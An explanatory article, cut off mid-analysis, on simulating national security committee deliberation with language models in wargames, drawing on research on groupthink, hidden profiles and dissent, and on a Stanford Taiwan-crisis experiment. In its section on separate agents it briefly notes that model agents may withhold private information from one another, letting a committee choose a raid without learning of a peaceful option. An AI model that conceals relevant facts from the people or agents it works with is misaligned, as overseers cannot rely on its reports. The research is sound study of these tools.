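# Simulating national security team deliberation with language models in wargames

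## How a language model plays a team of advisers

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for one side in an invented conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. Governments, armed forces and research institutes use wargames to train officials and to study how a crisis might unfold. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) also includes disaster response and technology problems among the possible topics. It distinguishes quantitative games, in which players choose from a fixed list of moves and rules determine the result, from qualitative games, in which players describe in their own words what they would do and a moderator decides what happens next.

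Many of these games are designed to study escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whichever side causes it. In a Taiwan simulation that *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reproduces, the American player's options range from passive peacetime activities, through naval passages and reconnaissance missions, to military operations against China.

Researchers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human players in wargames. Some have the model play a team of advisers who discuss the crisis before the team decides on a move. The value of this discussion depends on what it imitates and how the researchers generate it.

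### The committee and the game

The team is often a committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the President on foreign, military and domestic security policy. Cabinet-level officials sit on its Principals Committee. Second-ranking officials sit on the Deputies Committee, one level below, and prepare recommendations for their principals and the President. Under the Trump administration's presidential memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the deputy secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury regularly attend the Deputies Committee, as do the deputy director of national intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, neither of whom has a vote.

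Under the same memorandum, the Principals Committee reaches consensus only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains, and the minutes must show the votes. A formal nonconcurrence by one voting member sends the question to the full Council. The Council's staff must also report the officials' "views and differences" to the President accurately, so an objection can reach the President even if the other officials reject it.

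*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a wargame at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which people play the President's advisers. The format has ten to sixteen people act as a Principals Committee for two hours, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Many of the players in these runs were current or former officials. An expert first briefs them on a cyberattack that has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. The players question the expert, discuss the courses of action their staffs present, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide, and they must advise the President again.

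Discussion mattered in this game because the plausible answers were incompatible. If China had attacked, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. RAND's findings consist largely of what notetakers recorded about which judgments the recommendations depended on and what information the players lacked. The researchers would have learned little if each committee had submitted only its preferred option. A more ordinary reason to play in teams is that each official answers for a different department and none of them sees the whole problem.

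Deliberation among human players takes a lot of time. In October 2025 Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 player hours per run. Hogan and Brennen simulated a different exercise in under a minute on a consumer graphics card; that exercise takes a small human group twenty minutes or more. At that speed, a researcher can play the same crisis hundreds of times and look at the spread of outcomes.

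### From prompt to persona

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Models learn to do this from enormous quantities of human writing, which contains a lot of dialogue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn in this way to simulate many different characters, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that chatbot users talk to.

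A persona is the description of role, background or temperament that a researcher gives a model for one adviser, such as "You are the Deputy Secretary of State, a career diplomat wary of shows of force." In the simplest case, it is a few extra lines in the prompt. It is unclear how much those lines affect the model's decisions. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters of forty stories, then removed the persona at each of 3,846 decision points to see what the model would have done without it. The characters stayed recognisable throughout when the researchers interviewed them. But the persona changed how forcefully a character acted in fewer than one in five choices, and where it did, the model was more cautious without the persona. Crisis management is quite different from fiction, and the model may not be the more cautious one there. But advisers that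 all run on one model share that model's leanings, even when their personas differ.

### Four ways to seat the advisers

Suppose the coast guard of the fictional state of Varnia seizes an American cable-repair ship and its crew of fourteen in disputed waters. The Deputies Committee must recommend one of four responses by evening: a diplomatic protest, a destroyer sent to the area, a cyberattack on the coast guard's radar, or a raid to free the crew. Three members each know something the others don't. The Deputy Secretary of State has a private offer from Varnia's foreign minister to release the crew within two days. The deputy director of national intelligence has an intercept suggesting that the coast guard captain acted without orders. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs knows that a rescue team can reach the ship only tonight. Taken alone, the vice chairman's fact is a reason to launch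 the raid, but the other two are reasons to wait.

In a **direct decision**, the researcher puts the briefing into one prompt, with the three private facts if the design calls for them, and asks which option the committee would recommend. The model names one without simulating a discussion among the advisers. A recent model may write out some reasoning before it answers, which still counts as direct decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similarly simple setup, in which eight countries were each played by a single agent that picked from 27 preset actions over a simulated 14-day crisis.

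**Scripted dialogue.** There is again one prompt, which now contains every member's persona along with the briefing, the options and all three private facts. The researcher asks the model to write the committee's discussion, and the model produces it as one continuous text, including the order in which members speak. The researcher then asks the same model, with the finished script still in its input, to fill in the committee's decision. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used this arrangement at Stanford for simulated teams of six, which it compared with human experts and with direct decision. In the Varnia script, the vice chairman can propose the raid and the Deputy Secretary of State can reveal the foreign minister's offer in the next line. No other member has to ask for this information, because the prompt for the whole script included it from the start.

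**Separate agents.** Each adviser is now a separate run of a model, called an agent, with its own prompt. Only the Deputy Secretary's prompt contains the offer. A controlling program sends the briefing to the first agent, adds the reply to a shared transcript, and passes that transcript to the next agent. The others learn of the offer only if the Deputy Secretary's agent includes it in a message, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that agents may or may not share information that only they have. The committee can therefore recommend the raid without the other advisers learning that there is a peaceful way out.

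Designers who use separate agents must also decide who speaks when, whereas in a script the author decides. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents debate health financing for twenty rounds, and each message is added to the transcript that the next agent reads. In the simulated meetings of *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025), the current speaker nominates the next one and can call a vote to end the scene. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members first answer independently, and then a software router decides who replies to which contribution.

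Finally, the simulation needs a way to turn the discussion into a decision, such as a vote or a model instance acting as chair. In Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's software, each team member answers alone and a designated leader merges the answers, so the team has several agents but they don't converse.

**Human players with simulated staff.** A person chairs the meeting and models play the advisers. The player reads the briefing, asks the military adviser how long the rescue team can wait, asks the diplomatic adviser whether Varnia has been in touch, and then decides. Hogan and Brennen suggest that the advisers could have different personas or even run on different models. The advisers' prompts can contain the same facts or different ones. Players in the RAND game also worked from options attributed to their staffs, but the research team had written those options in advance. The weak point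 of this setup is that the player may never learn of Varnia's offer if the diplomatic adviser leaves it out.

### One author or several

A dialogue scripted by one model can look identical to an exchange between separate agents, but the two methods produce different results. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran the same everyday encounters both ways with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over goods. They reached a sale in 94 percent of encounters when a single model wrote both parts, but in only 30 percent when two agents each held only their own instructions. In another task, two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common. The friend's name came up, on average, 13 percent of the way through the scripted conversations, where the model had both lists of friends, and 39 percent of the way through those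 between separate agents.

Access to information explains only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues added a condition in which two agents still took turns but could read each other's goals and secrets. This raised their success at finding a mutual friend to about the level of the scripts, but they still scored well below the scripts at haggling. Presumably a model that writes both parts of a script can steer them towards a deal, whereas each agent writes only its own side and can walk away.

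Even when one model has all the information, it also matters whether it writes the conversation all at once or one turn at a time. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had models continue 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates for thirty turns each. Another model rated how collaborative the conversations were on a ten-point scale. The human originals scored 5.7. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7 when it wrote all thirty turns at once and 8.6 when it wrote them one at a time, while GPT-5.1 scored 9.9 and 9.2. Writing one turn at a time therefore made the conversations slightly less collaborative, but they still scored well above the human originals.

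None of these conversations concerned a military crisis, and the haggling involved only two parties and models that are now old. The size of the gap may well be different for six deputies on a current model. There is still reason to expect some gap, because a model of any age that writes the whole script has every adviser's secrets in its prompt. If scripted advisers agree too readily, that is evidence about how a model writes a meeting, and separate agents might behave better or worse. A convincing transcript is also little help in telling which arrangement is closer to real deliberation, since human raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues found the scripts more natural than the conversations between separate agents.

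Any of these arrangements can be assessed by whether the discussion contains dissent and whether it changes the decision. Dissent here means a stated position against the group's leading option, with a reason that the others must answer or ignore. Either can occur without the other. In Qian's model committees, which debated political and social questions, at least 70 percent of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions and fewer than 20 percent did under hostile ones, yet the first and last answers gave the same choice in over 90 percent of comparisons. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the agents often changed their positions, but did so about as much when they could not see one another's contributions. The Varnia committee might likewise argue at length and still recommend what its members favoured at the outset, or drift towards the raid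 without any argument having caused the shift.

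## What disagreement does in human advisory groups

Real committees sometimes agree too easily, so a simulated one that does the same is not necessarily unrealistic. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have studied when discussion among advisers improves a decision and when it only makes everyone more confident in it. Their evidence comes from a few famous historical cases and from laboratory experiments, none of which concerned a military crisis. In the experiments, groups made up mostly of students chose job candidates or settled compensation claims.

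### Groupthink and its critics

In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's army defeated them within days. The CIA had planned the invasion, and President Kennedy's closest advisers had gone along with it. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why such able people had done so. In *Groupthink*, he blamed a way of thinking in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

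The advisers never challenged the CIA's mistaken assumptions that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down an uprising. Yet some of the people involved had doubts. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but then raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. The President's brother Robert took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to press his objections further. Rusk knew that three officials outside the group opposed the plan, but did not pass on their objections. The President probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt before anyone else could say whether they shared it. When he polled the members at the most important meeting,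 he did not call on Schlesinger.

In October 1962 largely the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles on the island. Janis counted this as a success and credited the changes Kennedy had made to the group's procedures. He drew much of his list of nine recommendations from this group and from the planners of the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. The leader should hold back his own preference at the start and ask every member to voice doubts. Subgroups should meet under different chairmen, and the whole group should hold a "second-chance" meeting before it commits itself. At least one member should be assigned to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority's position. In a dispute with a rival state, the group should also spend a sizeable block of time on the rival's warning signals and on alternative accounts of its intentions.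 Janis admitted that a crisis may not allow time for all this.

The comparison is attractive because the membership hardly changed. But it rests on two cases whose outcomes Janis knew before he looked for their causes, and Kennedy's advisers entered the second crisis after the humiliation of the first, which may have taught them more than any procedure did. According to a research review from the reference publisher EBSCO, Turner and Pratkanis concluded in 1998 that no study had supported Janis's original model. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, add that much groupthink research relies on people's ratings of past discussions. Someone who believes that good groups argue may remember more argument in a group that did well.

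There is also evidence against Janis's main principle, that the danger grows with the group's amiability. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in an invented case. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best, but when each member held some clues that no one else had, groups in which at least two members already knew each other did best. Familiarity apparently made people more willing to share what they had. Janis's account of how objections disappear from meetings is more persuasive than his prediction of which meetings this will happen in.

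### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, was more concerned with which views reach the President. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he proposed that the executive should turn the disagreements that departments already have into a balanced debate. The executive would make sure that every interesting option has an advocate, help advocates who lack the resources to argue effectively, and correct malfunctions in the process before they distort the choice. These resources include access to the President, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press, and an official with none of them can lose despite making an excellent case.

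George thought disagreement between departments was not enough unless someone managed it. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist I. M. Destler, is the American stock of biological weapons. The weapons had few real supporters beyond one specialised branch of the Army, but the heads of the Defense and State Departments both thought proposing to give them up would be too damaging politically. President Nixon eventually renounced the weapons, and Destler gave much of the credit to a new system of formal policy studies in the National Security Council.

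One objection to multiple advocacy is that it takes time. Roger Hilsman, one of the three officials whose warnings Rusk kept from the Bay of Pigs group, had argued in 1959 that this kind of policy debate works only when there is no need for speed. George conceded that crises strain multiple advocacy just when it matters most. The debate also needs a referee, but an official strong enough to restrain cabinet members will usually have a policy of their own to promote. Severe conflict can also keep a group from agreeing at all, as Joseph Bower, who simulated 58 budget committees of three Harvard business students each, recognised. George replied that Bower's committees had no leader. A president who listens to the debate and then decides does not need the advisers to agree.

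The evidence that multiple advocacy improves decisions is mostly historical. George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, names the missile crisis among the cases in which it helped, so the two theories rely on the same success as evidence. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, describes excessive conformity and destructive conflict as dangers that presidents must both avoid and balance against each other. Laboratory research provides some indirect support for multiple advocacy. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups following an advocacy procedure brought up more of their information than groups in free discussion.

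### Facts that only one member knows

Historians can rarely say what the best decision would have been, but experimenters can set it in advance by writing the facts themselves. They can then divide those facts among the group so that no member can identify the best option alone, a design psychologists call a hidden profile.

Suppose three deputies are responding to the Varnian seizure of the American ship from the earlier example, and must choose between a raid to free the crew and waiting for diplomacy. There are four reasons to raid (r1 to r4) and seven reasons to wait (w1 to w7), all equally strong. All three deputies know the four reasons to raid and one of the reasons to wait. Each also knows two reasons to wait that the others don't. The numbers come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985).

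| | Reasons to wait | Reasons to raid | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | w1, w2, w3 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | raid, 4 to 3 |
| Intelligence | w1, w4, w5 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | raid, 4 to 3 |
| Joint Chiefs | w1, w6, w7 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | raid, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | w1 to w7 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | wait, 7 to 4 |

If the deputies voted before the discussion, they would unanimously choose the raid. The vote would reverse if each of the three deputies shared just one private reason, because everyone would then know five reasons to wait (three of their own and two from colleagues) and only four to raid.

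Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why groups may not get even that far. Any of the three deputies can bring up a fact they all know, but only one can bring up a private fact. If each deputy has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a common fact has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, chance of coming up, while a private one has a 40 percent chance. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. The deputies all favour the raid, so they have little inclination to volunteer reasons against it.

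Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of A's good points, though the four members together had all eight. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though the students knew that their colleagues might have information they lacked. After the discussion, they remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of the drawbacks that their colleagues could have told them about. The seven groups that chose A all happened to start with at least two members who already preferred A.

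Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help. In some groups they gave two members facts that favoured B and the other two facts that favoured C, hoping the argument would bring out the case for A. These groups chose A no more often than groups whose facts all pointed to B (12 percent against 24 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). But handing out conflicting facts does not reliably produce conflicting opinions. By a later count, the members' preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

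Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by assigning students to groups according to preferences they had already stated. The students read about four applicants for a pilot's job and said which one they preferred before joining a group of three. All 19 groups with complete information chose the best applicant. When the information was scattered among the members, the best applicant was chosen by 2 of 28 groups (7 percent) in which all three members preferred the same inferior applicant, 12 of 46 (26 percent) in which members disagreed but none favoured the best applicant, and 26 of 42 (62 percent) in which members disagreed and one favoured the best applicant.

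The second result is the surprising one, because everyone in those groups was wrong at the start. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making the discussion longer and more thorough. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts. Unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent, and one of them compared preferences and chose without mentioning any facts. The extra talk probably helped because it brought out private information. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an earlier experiment in which groups chose the winner of a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

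The rise from 7 to 26 percent deserves caution because it only just reached statistical significance, and even at the higher rate, nearly three quarters of the groups chose wrongly. The experimenters had also told the students that a correct answer existed and that they could find it by combining what they knew, an assurance nobody can give a Deputies Committee.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

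If disagreement is useful and scarce, an easy remedy is to assign someone to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that this would work and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss compensation for a personal injury. The members all favoured a low award, under $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the experimenters had written. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments, word for word.

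Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons why their own view had been right.

The second experiment ruled out one obvious explanation, that a devil's advocate seems not to believe the argument. An accomplice typed the same prewritten dissent into eight rounds of discussion of a management problem. The accomplice was simply a dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in three others, where the group either did not know the accomplice's real opinion, knew it was the opposite, or knew it matched the argument. Only the plain dissenter led participants to think of more solutions and more creative ones. Even the devil's advocate known to believe the argument had no such effect. Nemeth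 suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot persuade that person to drop it. Her account gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants.

Other experiments had similar, though less stark, results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their favourite option. Reviews from the 1990s still credit assigned dissent with better group decisions, although part of the benefit may come from the more orderly procedure. Assigned dissent may work best when added to real disagreement. When Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two options several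 times, groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were the least inclined to persist with a losing course.

Nemeth's sincere and assigned dissenters wrote identical lines, and the difference lay in what listeners believed about the speaker. This is awkward for anyone who reads transcripts, because the dissenters' lines don't show that difference. A researcher who gives a model the persona of a sceptic is also assigning dissent, but how the other simulated advisers respond to it cannot be inferred from the human results.

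### Group polarisation

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. Research on this effect does not support the idea that a committee will act with more restraint if it talks for longer.

A common explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members persuade each other with arguments their colleagues haven't heard, and when a group leans one way, most of those arguments support that side. Suppose the ship crisis now offers seven reasons to raid and four to wait. Every deputy knows all four reasons to wait, the same four reasons to raid, and one more reason to raid that no other deputy knows. Each arrives leaning slightly towards the raid, by five reasons to four. After they share everything they know, the count is seven to four and the committee is much keener to raid, although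 nobody has conformed or misled anyone. If the reasons had favoured waiting, the same exchange would have made the deputies more cautious.

In the student elections, too, opinion mostly moved towards whoever was ahead. With full information, support for the best candidate rose from 67 to 85 percent during the discussion. When the facts were divided up in a way that favoured B, the weaker choice, support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent.

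Janis gives a more social explanation for the same result. He thought that members who are gentle with each other are often harsh towards outsiders, and that such groups find it easy to authorise bombing and hard to discuss alternatives. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) similarly proposes a "runaway norm" in Kennedy's group and in the circle around Nixon that produced the Watergate scandal. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note from earlier work that groups polarise less when their members disagree beforehand. A simulated committee that escalates after discussion has therefore not necessarily discussed badly, and judging whether it has requires knowing its members' initial positions.

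### Five tests for a transcript

This research suggests five tests for a discussion among advisers, whether people or models. Most of the tests require information beyond the transcript, such as a private vote beforehand or a list of who knew what.

1. Members start from different positions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that this helped even when every position was wrong. The researcher should ask each adviser separately before anyone speaks, because an opening statement may already echo the one before it. Model advisers can fail here simply because they all run on the same model. The test would miss groups that begin divided and then ignore their differences. It would also fault a group that is unanimous for good reason, like the 19 groups of students who had complete information.

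2. Speakers answer each other's reasons. A member who says that the foreign minister's offer may be a trick has answered the diplomat, whereas one who says "I favour the raid" has only voted. But the CIA's men answered every doubt about the Bay of Pigs, promptly and at length, and the Bay of Pigs meetings might well pass. A quick rebuttal can close a question that others wanted to pursue. The test also overlooks the listener who changes their mind without saying anything.

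3. Privately held information comes out. To apply this test, the researcher must give each adviser some facts that the others lack and count how many reach the group. It tells us nothing about a committee whose members all read the same briefing, and a scripted dialogue can pass it too easily, since one model writes it with all the facts to hand. Nor does disclosure guarantee that anyone uses the fact. As *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* notes, people stick to mistaken first preferences even when there is no group to influence them.

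4. A minority view meets a rebuttal or survives, and does not just vanish. The reader follows each objection to the end of the meeting and checks whether someone answered it, whether its holder withdrew it for a stated reason, or whether the recommendation records it. Schlesinger's strongest objections would escape this test altogether, because he put them in a memorandum and kept them out of the discussion. A dissenter can also survive as a mascot. President Johnson used to greet Bill Moyers, an aide with doubts about the Vietnam War, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Janis describes how the group tolerated such doubts as long as they left its basic assumptions alone.

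5. The talk changes the decision. This calls for a comparison with the advisers' private votes beforehand, and preferably with advisers who receive the same facts and time but no discussion, since model agents may shift their positions without reading each other at all. Replays of recorded human discussions allow a more direct comparison with people. A change is not always an improvement, because polarisation and pressure to conform change decisions too. A thorough discussion may also leave a sound first choice exactly where it was, and this test would count that discussion as a failure.

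## The Stanford experiment: what the simulated advisers said to each other

The closest comparison between simulated and human committees comes from Stanford, where Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to teams of national security experts and to language models. The experts discussed the crisis before choosing their moves. For the simulated teams, a model wrote a discussion and then chose the moves, so the researchers could compare the conversations as well as the decisions.

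### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The game takes place in 2026. The United States has announced that it will send Taiwan advanced missiles and artillery, and China has responded with exercises that resemble an invasion rehearsal. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts are now near the Taiwan Strait. Small vessels of the Chinese maritime militia, many of them fishing boats, keep manoeuvring dangerously close to them. When a helicopter approaches a destroyer with mechanical trouble, the militia fire at it with light weapons. No damage is reported, and the American commander does not shoot back. But the crews are overworked, and their officers are struggling to interpret the rules of engagement, which tell them when they may open fire.

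The strike group has a new AI system that links the defences of all its ships. It can select targets and fire by itself or leave the decision to fire to a person. It is 25 to 30 percent more effective when it fires by itself, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The commander wants permission to switch it on, which only the President can give. The President asks the Deputies Committee for a recommendation and sets three priorities: protect American lives, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalating the crisis.

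The deputy national security adviser chairs the six-member committee. The other members are the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy director of national intelligence, the Deputy Secretary of State, and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

In the opening move, each team describes the outcome it wants and picks any number of seven orders. Four concern the use of force in general: fire at Chinese vessels that come too close, return fire only, fire only with presidential approval, or hold fire at all costs. The other three concern the new system. Under auto-fire, it selects the targets and shoots. With a human trigger, it selects the targets and a person decides whether to shoot. Under full human control, a person does both. The researchers varied two facts in the briefing: how often the system had assessed threats correctly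 in tests (70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive).

The President then sets the system to fire automatically, whatever the team recommends. Three days later it shoots at militia vessels and causes heavy Chinese casualties. In some games China denounces the United States but calls for calm. In others it declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to control flights to and from the island. The teams then choose from fourteen responses, including diplomacy, economic incentives, cyber operations and an invasion.

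The human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia. The numbers of players, teams and models differ between versions of the paper. The version that Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, covers two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 107 players in 21 teams. The latest version adds a third model, GPT-4o, and has 214 players in 48 teams. Those teams averaged about 4.5 members, so not every team can have filled all six seats.

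### How the models played the same game

In an arrangement called scripted dialogue, one run of a model played a whole team. The prompt described six players and told the model that it would help simulate a wargame "conducted by a team of humans", whose behaviour it should reproduce as accurately as possible. The researchers sampled the players' ages, genders, education and professional experience from a survey the experts had filled in. Each simulated adviser therefore had both a personal background and a role in the game, such as a retired intelligence officer playing the Deputy Secretary of State.

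After the briefing, the researchers asked the model to write the players' conversation about the questions on the form, but not to answer them yet. The model wrote about 350 words at a time, and in the main comparison it wrote three passages for each move, about 1,050 words in total. Then it filled in the same form the experts had used. The three variations in the scenario made eight versions of the game. For each combination of model and prompt, ten simulated teams played each version, for a total of 80 games.

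For each of the 21 actions, the researchers compared how often the experts and the simulated teams chose it. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. In the conference version, which had fewer than half as many human teams, the counts were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. More data usually makes differences easier to detect, so if the analysis was otherwise the same, the increase is mild evidence that the resemblance is real. But the count gives every action equal weight, so a model that differed from the experts only on whether to open fire would still score 20 out of 21.

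The models also responded to changes in the scenario much as the experts did. In the conference version, China's reaction, but not the crew's training, changed the choices of both groups. The accuracy of the AI system affected the models' choices, while the experts showed only a tendency in that direction. This difference may not be real, because an effect that is detectable in 80 games can easily go undetected with 21 teams.

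### Farcical harmony

The simulated advisers' conversations were much less lifelike than their choices. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the advisers, who made only short statements and rarely disagreed. Almost every adviser spoke exactly once, usually naming a preferred option and arguing for and against it, without addressing earlier remarks except to agree with them. The main exception was the discussion of the AI system, in which the advisers briefly considered its accuracy and sometimes objected to auto-fire. GPT-4 wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's choices matched the experts' on more actions.

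The researchers published excerpts from six games, three by each of these models, in which the committee discusses its orders for the first move.

| Excerpt | Proposal that met an objection | What its proposer did next | Orders chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, example 1 | Auto-fire (Indo-Pacific commander) | Did not speak again | Return fire only, human trigger |
| GPT-3.5, example 2 | None | | Return fire only, human trigger |
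| GPT-3.5, example 3 | None | | Return fire only, full human control |
| GPT-4, example 1 | Auto-fire (vice chairman) | Did not speak again | Return fire only, presidential approval, human trigger |
| GPT-4, example 2 | None | | Return fire only, human trigger |
| GPT-4, example 3 | Auto-fire (vice chairman) | Accepted the chair's plan | Return fire only, human trigger |
| | Presidential approval (Deputy Secretary of State) | Accepted the chair's plan | |

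The six excerpts contain four direct objections to a colleague's proposal, and nobody defends a proposal after an objection. Three of the four concern auto-fire, and each time the deputy director of national intelligence speaks immediately after the proposal and urges caution. In four of the excerpts, including all three by GPT-4, the members other than the chair speak in the order the briefing lists their roles. The model seems to have gone down the list and given each official something suitable to say.

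An adviser can also weaken their own dissent within a single speech. In GPT-4's second example, the Deputy Secretary of State would prefer to hold fire at all costs but immediately concedes that this might be impractical, so nobody else has to respond. The decision also does not always follow from the conversation. GPT-3.5's third example ends with the chair proposing to combine a human trigger with full human control, but the model then chose full human control and return fire only on the form.

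All six committees chose to return fire only. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 almost always settled on this option first, and GPT-4 mostly did too. The option is sensible, but it is also second on the list. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports earlier research which found that models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list and change their answers when the order changes. The printed Stanford prompts list the options in one fixed order. If position influenced the choice, it would have influenced all six advisers in the same direction, because one model wrote all their lines.

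### Pacifists and sociopaths

The researchers also tested whether the simulated players' characteristics affected the actions chosen. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no statistically significant difference. Describing every player on a team as a "strict pacifist", or every player as an "aggressive sociopath", also made no significant difference in either move.

The researchers could have missed a small effect. When they compared sets of 80 games in other parts of the study, the margin of error for a single action was often around 10 to 15 percentage points. But one would expect a committee of sociopaths and a committee of pacifists to differ by more than that over whether to shoot at fishing boats.

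The double identities may partly explain this. A human pacifist playing the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs might well argue as a general would, and the models may have written dialogue for the officials and ignored the people playing them. The results stayed the same when the researchers stressed in the prompt that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it. A two-word label may also have little effect compared with such a long briefing. The researchers concluded that the models did not adequately account for players' backgrounds.

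That conclusion covers only teams whose members all had the same temperament, so it leaves open what one pacifist among five hawks would do. The researchers also compared only the teams' actions, so the sociopaths may have talked differently and still chosen the same ones. Personas have made a difference in some other wargaming tools, so the result does not apply to every model and prompt. In this experiment, though, it rules out the simplest way of creating disagreement. Giving six advisers varied biographies does not create the real differences in preference that helped the human groups studied by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

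### One committee under the five tests

The advisers seriously disagree in GPT-4's first example, which makes it a better case for the five tests than the excerpts in which everyone agrees. The chair asks for everyone's views on the orders and immediately recommends returning fire only. The Deputy Secretary of Defense broadly agrees and adds a human trigger. The vice chairman then proposes auto-fire, citing the system's accuracy and the need to free the crew for other work. The deputy director of national intelligence warns of accidental escalation and prefers the human trigger. The Deputy Secretary of State wants presidential approval before any engagement. The Indo-Pacific commander suggests combining the order to return fire only with the human trigger and, ideally, presidential approval. The chair says the group is converging on these three orders and ends the discussion.

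The discussion gives little evidence that the members started from different positions. They named four different orders in five speeches, but a team could select several orders, so most of these suggestions were compatible. The members openly disagreed only about auto-fire. They did not vote privately before the discussion, and the model wrote each speech with the earlier ones already in its input. The chair also stated a preference at the outset, which Janis advised leaders not to do.

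The advisers hardly responded to each other's arguments. The risk of accidental escalation is a good argument against auto-fire, but it does not address the vice chairman's two points. The briefing put the system's accuracy at either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent. The case for auto-fire is much weaker in the lower range, but neither adviser mentioned a number. No one asked whether an exhausted crew could make every firing decision in time.

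The test about private information does not apply because every simulated adviser had the same briefing. The human teams also shared a briefing, but a former naval officer could still tell the others something about fire control that the briefing left out. In the script, the deputy director of national intelligence says that accurate, real-time intelligence is essential but does not provide any.

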